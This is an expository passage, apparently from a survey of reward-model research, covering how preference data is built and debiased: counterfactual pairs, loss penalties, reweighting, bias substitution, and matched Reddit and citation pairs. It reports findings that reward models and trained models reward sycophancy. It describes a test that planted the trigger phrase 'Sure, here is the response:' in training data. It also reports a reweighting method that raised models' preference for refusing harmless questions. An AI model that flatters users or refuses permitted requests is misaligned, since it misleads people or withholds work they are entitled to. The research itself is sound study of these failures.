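Training on the pooled choices produced most of the gain, and adding personal profiles produced a further gain barely distinguishable from chance. The written profiles did worst, largely because they led to shorter answers. After the researchers controlled for length, the model with learned profiles kept an advantage over the untrained model, while the pooled model lost more of its lead.

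*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found similarly small gains in the original PRISM data. Personal information improved the prediction of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how they weighed several features, especially length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to measure these differences well, so the small gains are not evidence that people want the same things. The kind of personal information also matters. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, but survey ratings of broad qualities such as creativity did not predict that weight.

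### Whether personal judges entrench mistakes

A judge trained on one person's choices can also learn that person's mistakes. If someone keeps choosing answers that agree with a misconception they hold, a personal judge will reward such answers. Pooled data might contain enough choices by better-informed people to outweigh theirs.

Kirk and colleagues found some support for this worry. An AI grader scored the models trained on PRISM choices 0.5 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than the other models, and participants tended to rate sycophantic conversations more highly even after the researchers controlled for length. But this comparison combines the personal and pooled models, so it does not show that personalisation makes the problem worse. The results also show that pooling does not protect against sycophancy. If most judges make the same error, a pooled judge passes it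 on to everyone, including people who would have chosen correctly.

One reply to the objection is to personalise how an answer is presented but not its facts. Length and format cause much of the disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, so this could satisfy many users without confirming anyone's false beliefs. It would not settle disputes about values, which are neither presentation nor simple fact. Another reply is to keep a personal judge close to a shared one. *PRISM-X* does this by training on each choice both with the user's profile and with a generic one. *P-GenRM* does it by averaging in similar users, though they may share the user's misconception.

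Holding the facts fixed is difficult if the data contains only choices. Ryan and colleagues point out that a single choice rarely shows whether the content or the presentation decided it. Someone who picks a short answer that agrees with them may want brevity or agreement. A personal judge can't learn which unless the person gives a reason or also compares answers that differ only in length or only in agreement.

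## Writing counterfactual pairs to separate value from surface

Pairs of answers that differ only in length, or only in how much they agree with the user, rarely occur by chance in a preference dataset, so researchers write them. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one item that differ in a single chosen property. Adding such pairs to the training data is called counterfactual data augmentation.

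### From a named feature to a training pair

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who measured how reward models respond to length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, also tried to correct those responses. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Name a feature, such as jargon.
2. Check both answers in each existing training pair for the feature. A program measures length, and a language model labels features such as jargon.
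3. Select pairs in which neither answer has it.
4. Have GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer so that it has the feature.
5. Pair the original winner with the rewritten loser, record the original winner as better, and train the reward model further on the new pairs.

Suppose a plain, complete answer about exercise and blood pressure beat a plain, incomplete one. To make a new pair, the researchers would keep the complete answer and rewrite the incomplete one with jargon like "hemodynamic homeostasis". They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For lists and jargon, they used 750 pairs and added 250 ordinary examples from Arena to keep the new data close to natural conversations.

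These are really conflict pairs, because the two answers differ in quality as well as in the feature. The difference in quality makes the label more likely to be right. If a builder added jargon to a good answer and labeled the new version worse, the label would be wrong whenever the jargon helped. If the builder added a list instead, the label would usually be wrong, since people in the earlier tests chose the list about nine times in ten.

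The drawback is that the rewritten answer always loses. The log-odds of the recorded choice are a − b in every new pair, so these pairs can't separate value from the absence of jargon, just as ordinary pairs can't separate value from the presence of jargon. A reward model that only penalised jargon would fit all the new pairs.

Mixing the new pairs with ordinary ones removes this ambiguity but can still overcorrect. The earlier 1,000 comparisons had 100 conflict pairs and judges who picked the better answer 90% of the time. If we add 100 written conflict pairs in which the better answer always wins, it wins 190 of the 200 conflict pairs. Then a − b = 2.94 while a + b is still 2.20, so length gets a weight of −0.37. The model learns to penalize length because only the human labels contain mistakes.

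### What the repair fixed

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes for each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
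|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both increases could be chance, but there was also little to correct, because the models already chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers slightly less often. A penalty could only push them further from the human rate. A builder therefore needs to compare the model with people before deciding whether to correct a bias.

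The repair also seems to have lowered each preference on all requests, without teaching the models when the feature helps. If a model preferred jargon at the original rate but its choices were unrelated to people's, it would disagree with them on 49% of pairs. Lowering that rate by 25.8 points would cut the disagreement to 34%, even if the model learned nothing about individual requests. That 15-point fall is close to the 17 points that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. For length, the same calculation predicts a fall of 5 points, and the measured fall was 3.4.

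They also combined 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. Disagreement fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, about as much as when they corrected each feature separately, and the average RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. Correcting several named features at once is therefore feasible.

### Answers borrowed from other requests

A builder can write pairs only for features that someone has thought of. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid having to name features by using answers from other requests. They divide the influences on a choice into a contextual signal, which depends on the request, and artifacts, which depend only on the answers. Moving an answer to another request changes its usefulness but not its length or use of bold type.

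For each request they draw two other requests at random and take the winner and loser from each. With the request's own two answers, that makes six answers and fifteen possible pairs, which they label by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the request, the original choice stands.
- If only one belongs, it wins. Eight pairs are of this kind.
- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie. Six pairs are of this kind.

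For the question about the capital of France, "Paris" beats a poem about a goldfish, and the poem ties with a page of tax advice. The second rule assumes that even a losing answer is acceptable for its own request. This is usually true because a language model wrote the answer for that request.

The new pairs dilute any artifact. Suppose 10% of the winning answers begin with the same phrase and none of the losing answers do. In the original data, an answer with the phrase always beats one without it. With the new pairs added, it does so only 53% of the time, if all fifteen pairs count equally and a tie counts as half a win.

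In one such test, Liu and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of some winning answers in the training data. They then put it before a random share of new answers and had reward models pick the best of several. The model trained with borrowed answers picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. A planted phrase is a fairly easy case, though, because unlike length, it has nothing to do with quality.

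Their method also raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. When they used the reward models to label data for training a language model, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. An AI judge decides those wins, so they are indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

Training on the extra pairs doesn't always remove the effect of artifacts on the choice, although Liu and colleagues state that it does. In an equation with one fixed weight for length, ties between off-topic answers of different lengths push that weight to zero. But their reward model takes both answers as input together and can learn a more complicated rule. If the better answer is always the longer one in the original data, a model could learn to prefer the on-topic answer, choose the longer one when both are on topic, and call a tie when neither is. This rule fits all fifteen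 pairs and still uses length to choose between relevant answers. Borrowed answers make such a rule harder to learn than "choose the longer one", but only a conflict pair between two relevant answers contradicts it.

### Changing what matters and changing what does not

Labeling two irrelevant answers as a tie teaches a reward model what to ignore, but not what to reward. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that adds training pairs for both purposes. In some pairs, a language model improves or damages a property that makes an answer good, such as accuracy, and the better version is labeled the winner. In others, only irrelevant properties change, and the two versions are labeled a tie.

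Adding a third feature to the earlier equation shows why both kinds are necessary. Let a, b and c be the weights on value, length and list formatting, and suppose the better answer is always longer and always contains a list. The table shows what each set of pairs determines about these weights if judges pick the better answer 90% of the time.

| Pairs in the data | What they determine | What stays open |
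|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | a + b + c = 2.20 | How the total is split |
| Plus ties that differ only in length | b = 0 | The split between value and lists |
| Plus pairs that differ only in value | a = 2.20 | Length could have a weight of 1 and lists −1 |
| Plus both | a = 2.20, b = 0, c = 0 | Nothing |

With ties alone, the model gives list formatting weight that belongs to value. With value-only pairs alone, it weights value correctly, but its weights on length and list formatting cancel only when the two occur together, so it misjudges a long answer without a list. With more surface features, a builder would need more kinds of ties.

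Theory also supports including ties, which are pairs of equal value that differ only in surface features. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model of preference training, adding such pairs makes the trained model less vulnerable to those features without weakening what it learns about value.

### Penalising features in the loss

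Other researchers add no pairs. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the loss instead. Their method is also called PRISM but has no connection with the dataset. It measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates its sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − λ₁K ) + λ₂ Σ cⱼ².

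K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when their features differ a lot. Each cⱼ is the correlation between the scores and feature j across the answers in the current training step. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two corrections.

The K term requires a wider score gap when the answers look alike on the surface, because value must then explain the choice. Its effect is small, since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. For a pair with a gap of 1, it raises the loss from 0.31 to at most 0.34. The second term directly penalises scores that rise or fall with a feature. Helpfulness is an odd feature to include, because for many requests it is much the same as value.

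On RM-Bench, the trained model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. The wrong answer is longer or more elaborate in style in the test's hard items, while the right answer is in the easy ones. The model still got only 46.9% of the hard items right, which is worse than guessing, compared with 90.6% of the easy ones. Several models without the penalty did better on the hard items, and the best got 53.0%.

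One possible explanation is that Ye and colleagues measured the correlation over answers to many different requests. If requests that call for long answers also tend to get lower scores, the overall correlation can be zero while the longer of two answers to the same request still scores higher. The correlation within each request matters more because a judge has to choose between answers to the same request.

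### Reweighting the pairs already collected

Wang and colleagues change how much each existing comparison counts. They trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on 74,508 pairs from the earlier Skywork collection. They then used noisy training steps to produce 400 slightly different versions of it, and measured each version's loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to training pair j is

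χⱼ = −Cov( φ, ℓⱼ − L ),

where ℓⱼ is the loss on that pair, L is the average training loss and Cov is the covariance across the versions. If versions that fit a pair unusually well also do well on the hard items, the susceptibility is negative, and giving the pair more weight should reduce the loss on hard items.

The researchers then calculated weights that should raise the loss on easy items and lower it on hard ones, and trained a new model with them. The weights averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5% were negative. In those cases the researchers swapped the winner and the loser, so the new model learned the opposite of the judge's choice.

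The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. Normal items pair answers of the same style. One version of the method used the losses on easy, normal and hard items as its three targets. The other had fifteen targets because it used these three losses separately for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question.

| Test | Before | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
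| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the model gained as much on hard items as it lost on easy ones. Some loss on easy items is expected when a model stops following style, because style helps it there. But accuracy on normal items, where style gives no help, did not improve, so the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content.

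Reweighting by length alone, with weights on the same scale, did much worse than using the susceptibility weights. The model overcorrected, becoming more accurate on hard items than on easy ones, and its RewardBench 2 score fell much more. The susceptibility weights correlated only weakly with the length difference (about −0.23), so they contain information that a word count does not.

They still penalised length where it was justified. One group of safety questions sounds alarming but is harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response helps the user, and the wrong one is a refusal, usually a short one. Accuracy on the easy items in this group fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% of them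 had their labels reversed. Setting the weights back to 1 reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on hard items.

With fifteen targets, accuracy on these items fell by only 1.7 points, but the method reversed 18% of all the labels and lowered the RewardBench 2 score more. Calculating the susceptibilities also took a lot of compute, about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, although the weights from the three-target version also worked on smaller and larger models of the same family. On a Llama model, they raised accuracy on hard items by only 2.8 points.

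Reweighting still needs counterfactual pairs. RM-Bench contains answers that a language model rewrote in plainer styles, and the method uses these rewrites to identify which preferences to reduce. The researchers also measured the result on the same items and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

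Making a reward model rely less on one surface feature can make it rely more on another. In the example with three features, suppose training starts with every weight at zero. Training on ordinary pairs alone gives value, length and lists a weight of 0.73 each. If the builder adds only the ties that differ in length, the weight on length falls to zero, but the weights on value and lists both rise to 1.10, so the preference for lists grows by about 50%.

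Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that a correction can also backfire when the other weights stay the same. Surface features tend to occur together in a language model's answers, so removing the reward for one changes which answers score highest overall. They compare a language model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward, and classify the outcomes by whether the true value of the answers rose and whether any other surface feature changed.

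| True value of the answers | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Whether a correction works can also depend on the data used to estimate it, so one that works with people's labels may fail with an AI judge's.

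Suppose a reward model gives one point for length and one for confidence, and the starting language model writes long hedged answers and short confident ones equally often. Both score 1, so training leaves them at 50% each. If a correction removes the point for length, only the confident answers score. The optimal trained model writes each answer in proportion to its starting share multiplied by exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β = 1, confident answers rise to 73%.

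A different starting model might write long confident answers and short hedged ones. Training would make 88% of its answers confident with the original reward and 73% with the corrected reward. If a model wrote all four combinations of length and confidence equally often, the share would be 73% with either reward. The reward model and the correction are the same in every case, so a builder can't predict which of these changes to expect by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers.

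Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting language model but end in successful correction, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, respectively. Every measurement on the fixed test answers is identical in all four cases, even measurements that include the answers' true value. They also prove that a builder can distinguish the outcomes by examining the answers the language model writes after training on each reward. This second proof adds less than it seems to, because it assumes that the builder can measure true value and has listed every surface feature that matters.

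In their main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, minus a length penalty. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
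| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the loss of trivia accuracy. The researchers interpret the result as the model harmfully substituting confidence for length. However, the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy. A model trained to be brief may also omit details or reasoning that it needs to answer correctly, in which case much of the damage would be overcorrection.

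They also retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), adjusts scores using the overall relationship between length and reward. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, four of the corrected models favoured shorter ones, and three of those had a stronger length preference than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes the length direction from a network, and it still improved results for four of the five models. A correction aimed at one feature can therefore work, but the fixed test alone can't confirm that it does.

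Of 30 published works on such corrections, none reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, including the two that Lamparth and colleagues retested, true value fell in at least one setting. Twelve others showed better answers after training but did not report what happened to a stated list of other features. The other 13 did not measure the effect on a trained model's answers.

The researchers recommend four checks:

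- Use the corrected reward model to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers, then measure whether the answers improved.
- Measure other surface features in those answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report whether the correction changed the overall size of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

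Length and sycophancy belong on the list partly because they are connected. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although it had no clear effect of that kind in the training experiment.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their repaired reward models on fixed answers, so their results can't rule out substitution. Correcting three features together did reduce the models' preference for all three, which leaves fewer features for a preference to shift to. The full set of checks still covers only the features the builder listed.

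### What a rewrite can get wrong

A language model told to lengthen an answer without changing anything else can't fully comply, because the extra words add content. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise adds jogging, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol. A person who prefers that version may want the added facts rather than the length. When Bharadwaj and colleagues instruct the model to make an answer vaguer, they also tell it to cover a wider range of topics, which changes the answer's content as well as its precision. If a pair meant to vary only length also varies value, it again determines only the sum of the two weights and can't separate them.

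Rewriting also leaves traces of the model that did it. In the repair data, GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answer, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's wording instead of jargon. The researchers avoided this in their tests by rewriting both versions. For training pairs, a builder could likewise have the model rewrite the winner too, while keeping it free of the feature. The builder could catch some of the remaining errors by measuring the other known features in both versions and discarding pairs in which those changed.

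Even a perfect rewrite can have the wrong label, because surface features sometimes matter. People preferred the longer version in about a third of the length tests and the jargon in about a fifth. Lamparth and colleagues point out that when a correction removes the useful part of a feature along with the rest, weakening it generally doesn't solve the problem. The label has to depend on the request. People can supply it by comparing the two versions for each request, and the dataset can include both requests that suit the feature and requests that don't.

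## Matching pairs taken from votes and citations

Builders can avoid paying people to compare answers by using judgements that people have already made in public, such as Reddit votes on comments and stories, or citations of research papers. These records are plentiful, but a comment's score also depends on how many people saw it, and a paper's citation count also depends on its age, its field and how well known its authors are. An item can therefore have a higher count than another without being better.

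Matching means pairing items that are alike in these other respects. Suppose l in the earlier equation records which of two papers is older, instead of which answer is longer. The log-odds that the first paper has more citations are then a·v + b·l. If both papers appeared in the same month, l is zero and age can't distort the weight on value.

Unlike conflict pairs, matched pairs leave *b* undetermined. For example, comparisons within one field provide no evidence about how to compare a physics paper with a biology paper. Any influence the builder did not match can still distort *a*.

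### Comments that scored higher although they came later

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Pukdee and colleagues used in their experiments. According to its Hugging Face page, SHP contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, so they share a question and an audience. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

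Earlier comments tend to score higher because more people see them. The builders therefore kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment came later. Suppose one comment has 20 points and a later one has 35. The later comment had less time to collect votes, so extra time can't explain its lead. If the earlier comment had the 35 points, its lead could come from quality or exposure, and the pair would stay out of the dataset. (The page's list of selection criteria states this rule backwards, but its description of the data fields confirms it.)

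As a side effect of this rule, the winner is always the later comment. A learned judge could therefore gain accuracy by rewarding signs of lateness, such as references to earlier answers. Length may be another sign, since long comments take longer to write. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that some of the information about which comment won lies only in the comments' relative lengths, although pairs with no difference in length are also informative.

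Reddit also shows scores publicly and puts popular comments near the top, so an early lead attracts more votes. Replying in Hugging Face's *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, the dataset's builders cite an estimate by Muchnik and colleagues that existing scores can influence voting by as much as 25% to 32%. They argue that the later comment must have overcome the earlier one's advantage, so the direction of the preference is valid even though early voters have more influence than late ones. This argument is convincing when the earlier comment already had a lead. But the rule sets no minimum time between comments, so if two appear a minute apart, a few chance votes could put the later one ahead from the start.

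A language model with 3 billion parameters correctly predicted the winner in 72.8% of the test pairs. Accuracy ranged from about 65% to 80% across forums, and the developers warn that a model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars. For the cooking forum, they got better results from fewer pairs by keeping at most five pairs per post and only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score. A gap that wide is less likely to come from chance votes.

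These accuracies measure how often a model picks the comment with more Reddit votes. The builders intend the labels to reflect helpfulness, but note that the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual, since most comments cite no sources.

### Stories written to one prompt

Voters on a story have even less to check than voters on an answer about cooking. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others write stories based on them. Each pair contains two stories written to the same prompt. The rules for including a pair are:

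- both stories have at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens;
- their upvote counts differ by at least 25%;
- the story with more upvotes came later.

The longer story won in 65% of the resulting pairs. Fein and colleagues then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which must have meant discarding at least 30% of them. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The test set is still in use, but *EnGRICH* (2026) notes that it contains repeated comparisons, so the number of distinct pairs is somewhat below 2,480.

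On the balanced test, a judge that follows only length scores 50%. But removing pairs according to which story won can overcorrect, because it multiplies the odds that the longer story wins by about 35/65, whether or not that story is better. This lowers the weight on length by 0.63. If voters ignored length and longer stories won because they were better, the weight should be zero but becomes −0.63. If voters liked length for its own sake, removing the pairs offsets some or all of that preference. The vote counts don't show which is true. Pairing stories of equal length would avoid this side effect but leave the weight on length undetermined.

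Fein and colleagues tested their rules by training small reward models on less carefully chosen pairs. With 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, accuracy on the LitBench test levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs chosen using posting time but not balanced for length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred longer stories. Pairs chosen by the full rules gave higher accuracy with far less data. The comparison somewhat favours the full rules, because the test pairs were chosen by the same rules.

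The best reward models trained on LitBench agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs, while the best chatbot without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73%. The researchers read 50 pairs to find out what the winners had in common. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a joke. Losing stories often felt dry or confusing, but grammatical errors were not typical of them. The votes therefore seem to reflect something about the writing, but they reflect what Reddit's users enjoy in a short story, and a slow, serious story might do badly for reasons unrelated to its quality.

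A further test used people who had not voted. Language models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a LitBench reward model selected the best and worst of each 64. Ten to thirteen crowd workers then compared each pair, choosing the story the reward model had rated best 57% of the time and the one it had rated worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The reward model's ratings carry over to new stories and new readers, but only weakly, considering that each pair compared the top and bottom of 64 stories. The test also relied on ordinary crowd workers rather than editors or writers.

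### Papers from the same field and date

Citations come from people with more expertise than most Reddit voters, and citing a paper takes more effort than voting on a post. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train models to judge research. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by expected citations.

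The citation pairs come from a pool of 2.1 million papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. Both papers in a pair had to be from the same subcategory and a similar date. One also had to have at least 8 more citations than the other, with a gap of at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations qualify because the gap is 8 citations, or 40%, but papers with 100 and 75 don't because the gap is only 25%. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

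The judge is given each paper's title, abstract and date, but no author names. It writes out its reasoning and then predicts which paper has more citations. Training rewards correct predictions. In testing, the judge is given each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so independent guesses would score 25%. The table shows the results for a model with 30 billion parameters.

| What the label measures | Pairs | Before training | After training |
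|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers from another archive | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer reviewers' ratings | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test, so citation data mainly helped a smaller model catch up with a large one. The gain on papers from 2025 also held for those published after the original model's release, so it didn't come only from memorized famous papers. The gain in biology was nine pairs and could be chance.

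The peer reviews come from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and are the closest thing to a check by independent experts. Reviewers rate a paper before it has had much time to gather citations. But Tong and colleagues used only papers in the top and bottom 10% of ratings, and excluded those on which reviewers disagreed most or were least confident. The typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result shows that the judge can tell very good submissions from very bad ones, but it doesn't show whether the judge can choose between papers closer in quality.

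Tong and colleagues also used a smaller judge to provide the reward when training a model to propose research ideas. Three chatbots, asked which idea would get more citations, chose the trained model's idea over the original model's in 81.5% of comparisons. With a judge that had not been trained on citation data, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on that data. Nobody carried out the ideas, so these results show only that language models rate the new ideas as likely to get more citations.

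### Creative writing with other differences removed

Researchers can also control the differences between test items more directly by having language models write the items and then screening them. Ying, Li and colleagues did this in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) for WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese. They criticise LitBench for using upvotes, which mix preference with popularity and timing. They used 11 trained annotators instead.

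Twenty language models wrote five responses to each request, in genres from poetry to advertising. An automatic check removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity and style. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths did not differ greatly.

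The table compares reward models that output only a score with ones that write out their reasoning first.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
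| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The score-only models average 52.7%, close to guessing, while the three models that reason first average about 65% over both languages. Ying and colleagues compare the 52.7% with 81.8%, which is the best reasoning model's result in English. One score-only model did as well in English as the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. AceMath represents score-only models poorly because its developers built it to judge mathematics. Its English results are almost identical to those of the Skywork Gemma model in every genre, which suggests a copying error in the published table.

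The reward models also learned from different data, so reasoning may not explain the best one's lead. Chatbots that reason at length before judging did no better on this test than other chatbots. LitBench offers a closer comparison because its models learned from the same pairs, and reasoning lowered their accuracy from 78% to 72%. But the models that reasoned had learned to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, which may not be the best way to reason about a story. Together, the two tests don't establish that reasoning improves judgements of fiction.

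Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for part of this gap, and the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A model could still do better on this test by favoring longer texts, and the researchers do not report how a judge that always picked the longer text would score.

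They also argue that the models are unstable because their accuracy varies so much by genre. On Chinese poetry, two of the score-only models had accuracies of 18.2% and 81.8%. That is 2 and 9 correct choices out of 11, so chance could explain much of the variation.

### Fashion, fame and the judgement of experts

Matching by field and date does not control for the popularity of topics within a field. Two machine-learning papers from the same month can share a subcategory even if one is about language models and the other is about a method that few people still use. The first will probably have more citations, whatever its quality. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the judge bases its choice partly on "citation momentum" and on how quickly each topic is changing. These are sensible ways to predict citations but have little to do with whether the research is sound.

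It is also hard to match papers on fame. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) cites earlier research on science to argue that citation metrics reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than quality. Tong and colleagues' judge isn't given authors' names, but if famous laboratories favour certain topics or abstract styles, it can learn to reward those.

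They tested this with 541 pairs of papers by the same computer scientist, in the same subcategory and publication quarter, and with 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these pairs, so neither fashionable topics nor the fame of one author explains the whole gain. However, two papers by the same scientist may have had different co-authors, and one may have appeared in a more prestigious journal. These controls applied only to the test pairs, so topic fashion and author fame still influence the training labels.

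Other researchers have tried to reduce the effect of prestige. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses the venue that accepted a paper as the label, which avoids waiting for citations but makes the venue's standing part of the label. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) compares papers that at least three experts recommended with papers from the same journal issue that no expert recommended. This matches the papers by date and journal, but the experts may not have noticed some of the papers they didn't recommend.

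Some tests presented as independent standards use the same proxies. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) score papers on seven measures, including citations (29.5% of the score), the journal's standing (15.3%), and the number of authors and countries (10.1%). They chose the weights according to how well each measure predicted citations and journal standing. A judge trained on citations could do well on this benchmark without recognising better research.

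Experts can judge quality separately from popularity if their instructions tell them to. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) asks experts which item is better made and tells them to ignore virality and follower counts. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether language models anticipate a research community's later choices, warns that agreement with those choices is not the same as merit. In its blinded study, experts considered model proposals that matched none of the community's choices less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that also matched none. The models therefore did not just have a different but equally good taste.

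One expert's opinion is still a weak standard. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that differences between judges explained 25% of the variation in expert ratings of published papers, while differences between papers and journals explained 15%. Journal prestige had almost no effect on the ratings. If the remaining variation is independent between ratings, averaging ten experts' ratings would raise the share explained by papers and journals to about 64%, so a useful check needs several experts per paper.

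Citation labels may also change as language models help to write papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) compared citations in literature reviews written by models with experts' choices from the same papers. Different models cited the same papers twice as often as chance would predict, but their citations overlapped with the experts' choices no more than chance would predict. If researchers let models choose their references, future citation counts will partly reflect the models' shared preferences, and matching papers by field and date won't remove that effect.

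## Recording criteria and reasons with each choice

A choice alone shows which item the judge preferred, but not why. In the robot example from Hwang and colleagues, every preferred box was both large and red, so the choices could not show which property mattered. A note such as "big enough for the toys" would have shown that it was size. Besides written reasons, builders can record how strongly the judge prefers the winner, how each item rates on separate attributes, or how well it meets a rubric, an explicit list of criteria for a good item.

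### One pair, five records

The table shows how one annotator might record the choice between "Paris." (A) and "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." (B).

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bare choice | B is better |
| Strength | B is slightly better |
| Attribute ratings, 0 to 4 | A: correctness 4, brevity 4, background 0. B: correctness 4, brevity 1, background 3 |
| Written reason | "Both are right, but B tells a visitor something about the city." |
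| Rubric | Names the right city: both. Adds background that a visitor could use: only B |

The strength of a preference alone can't separate value from length. In the earlier equation, it would improve the estimate of a + b but not show how much comes from each. Both answers got full marks for correctness, so correctness did not decide this choice. Without the written reason, we wouldn't know that the annotator had a visitor in mind. A builder can also reuse the rubric to judge other answers to the same request.

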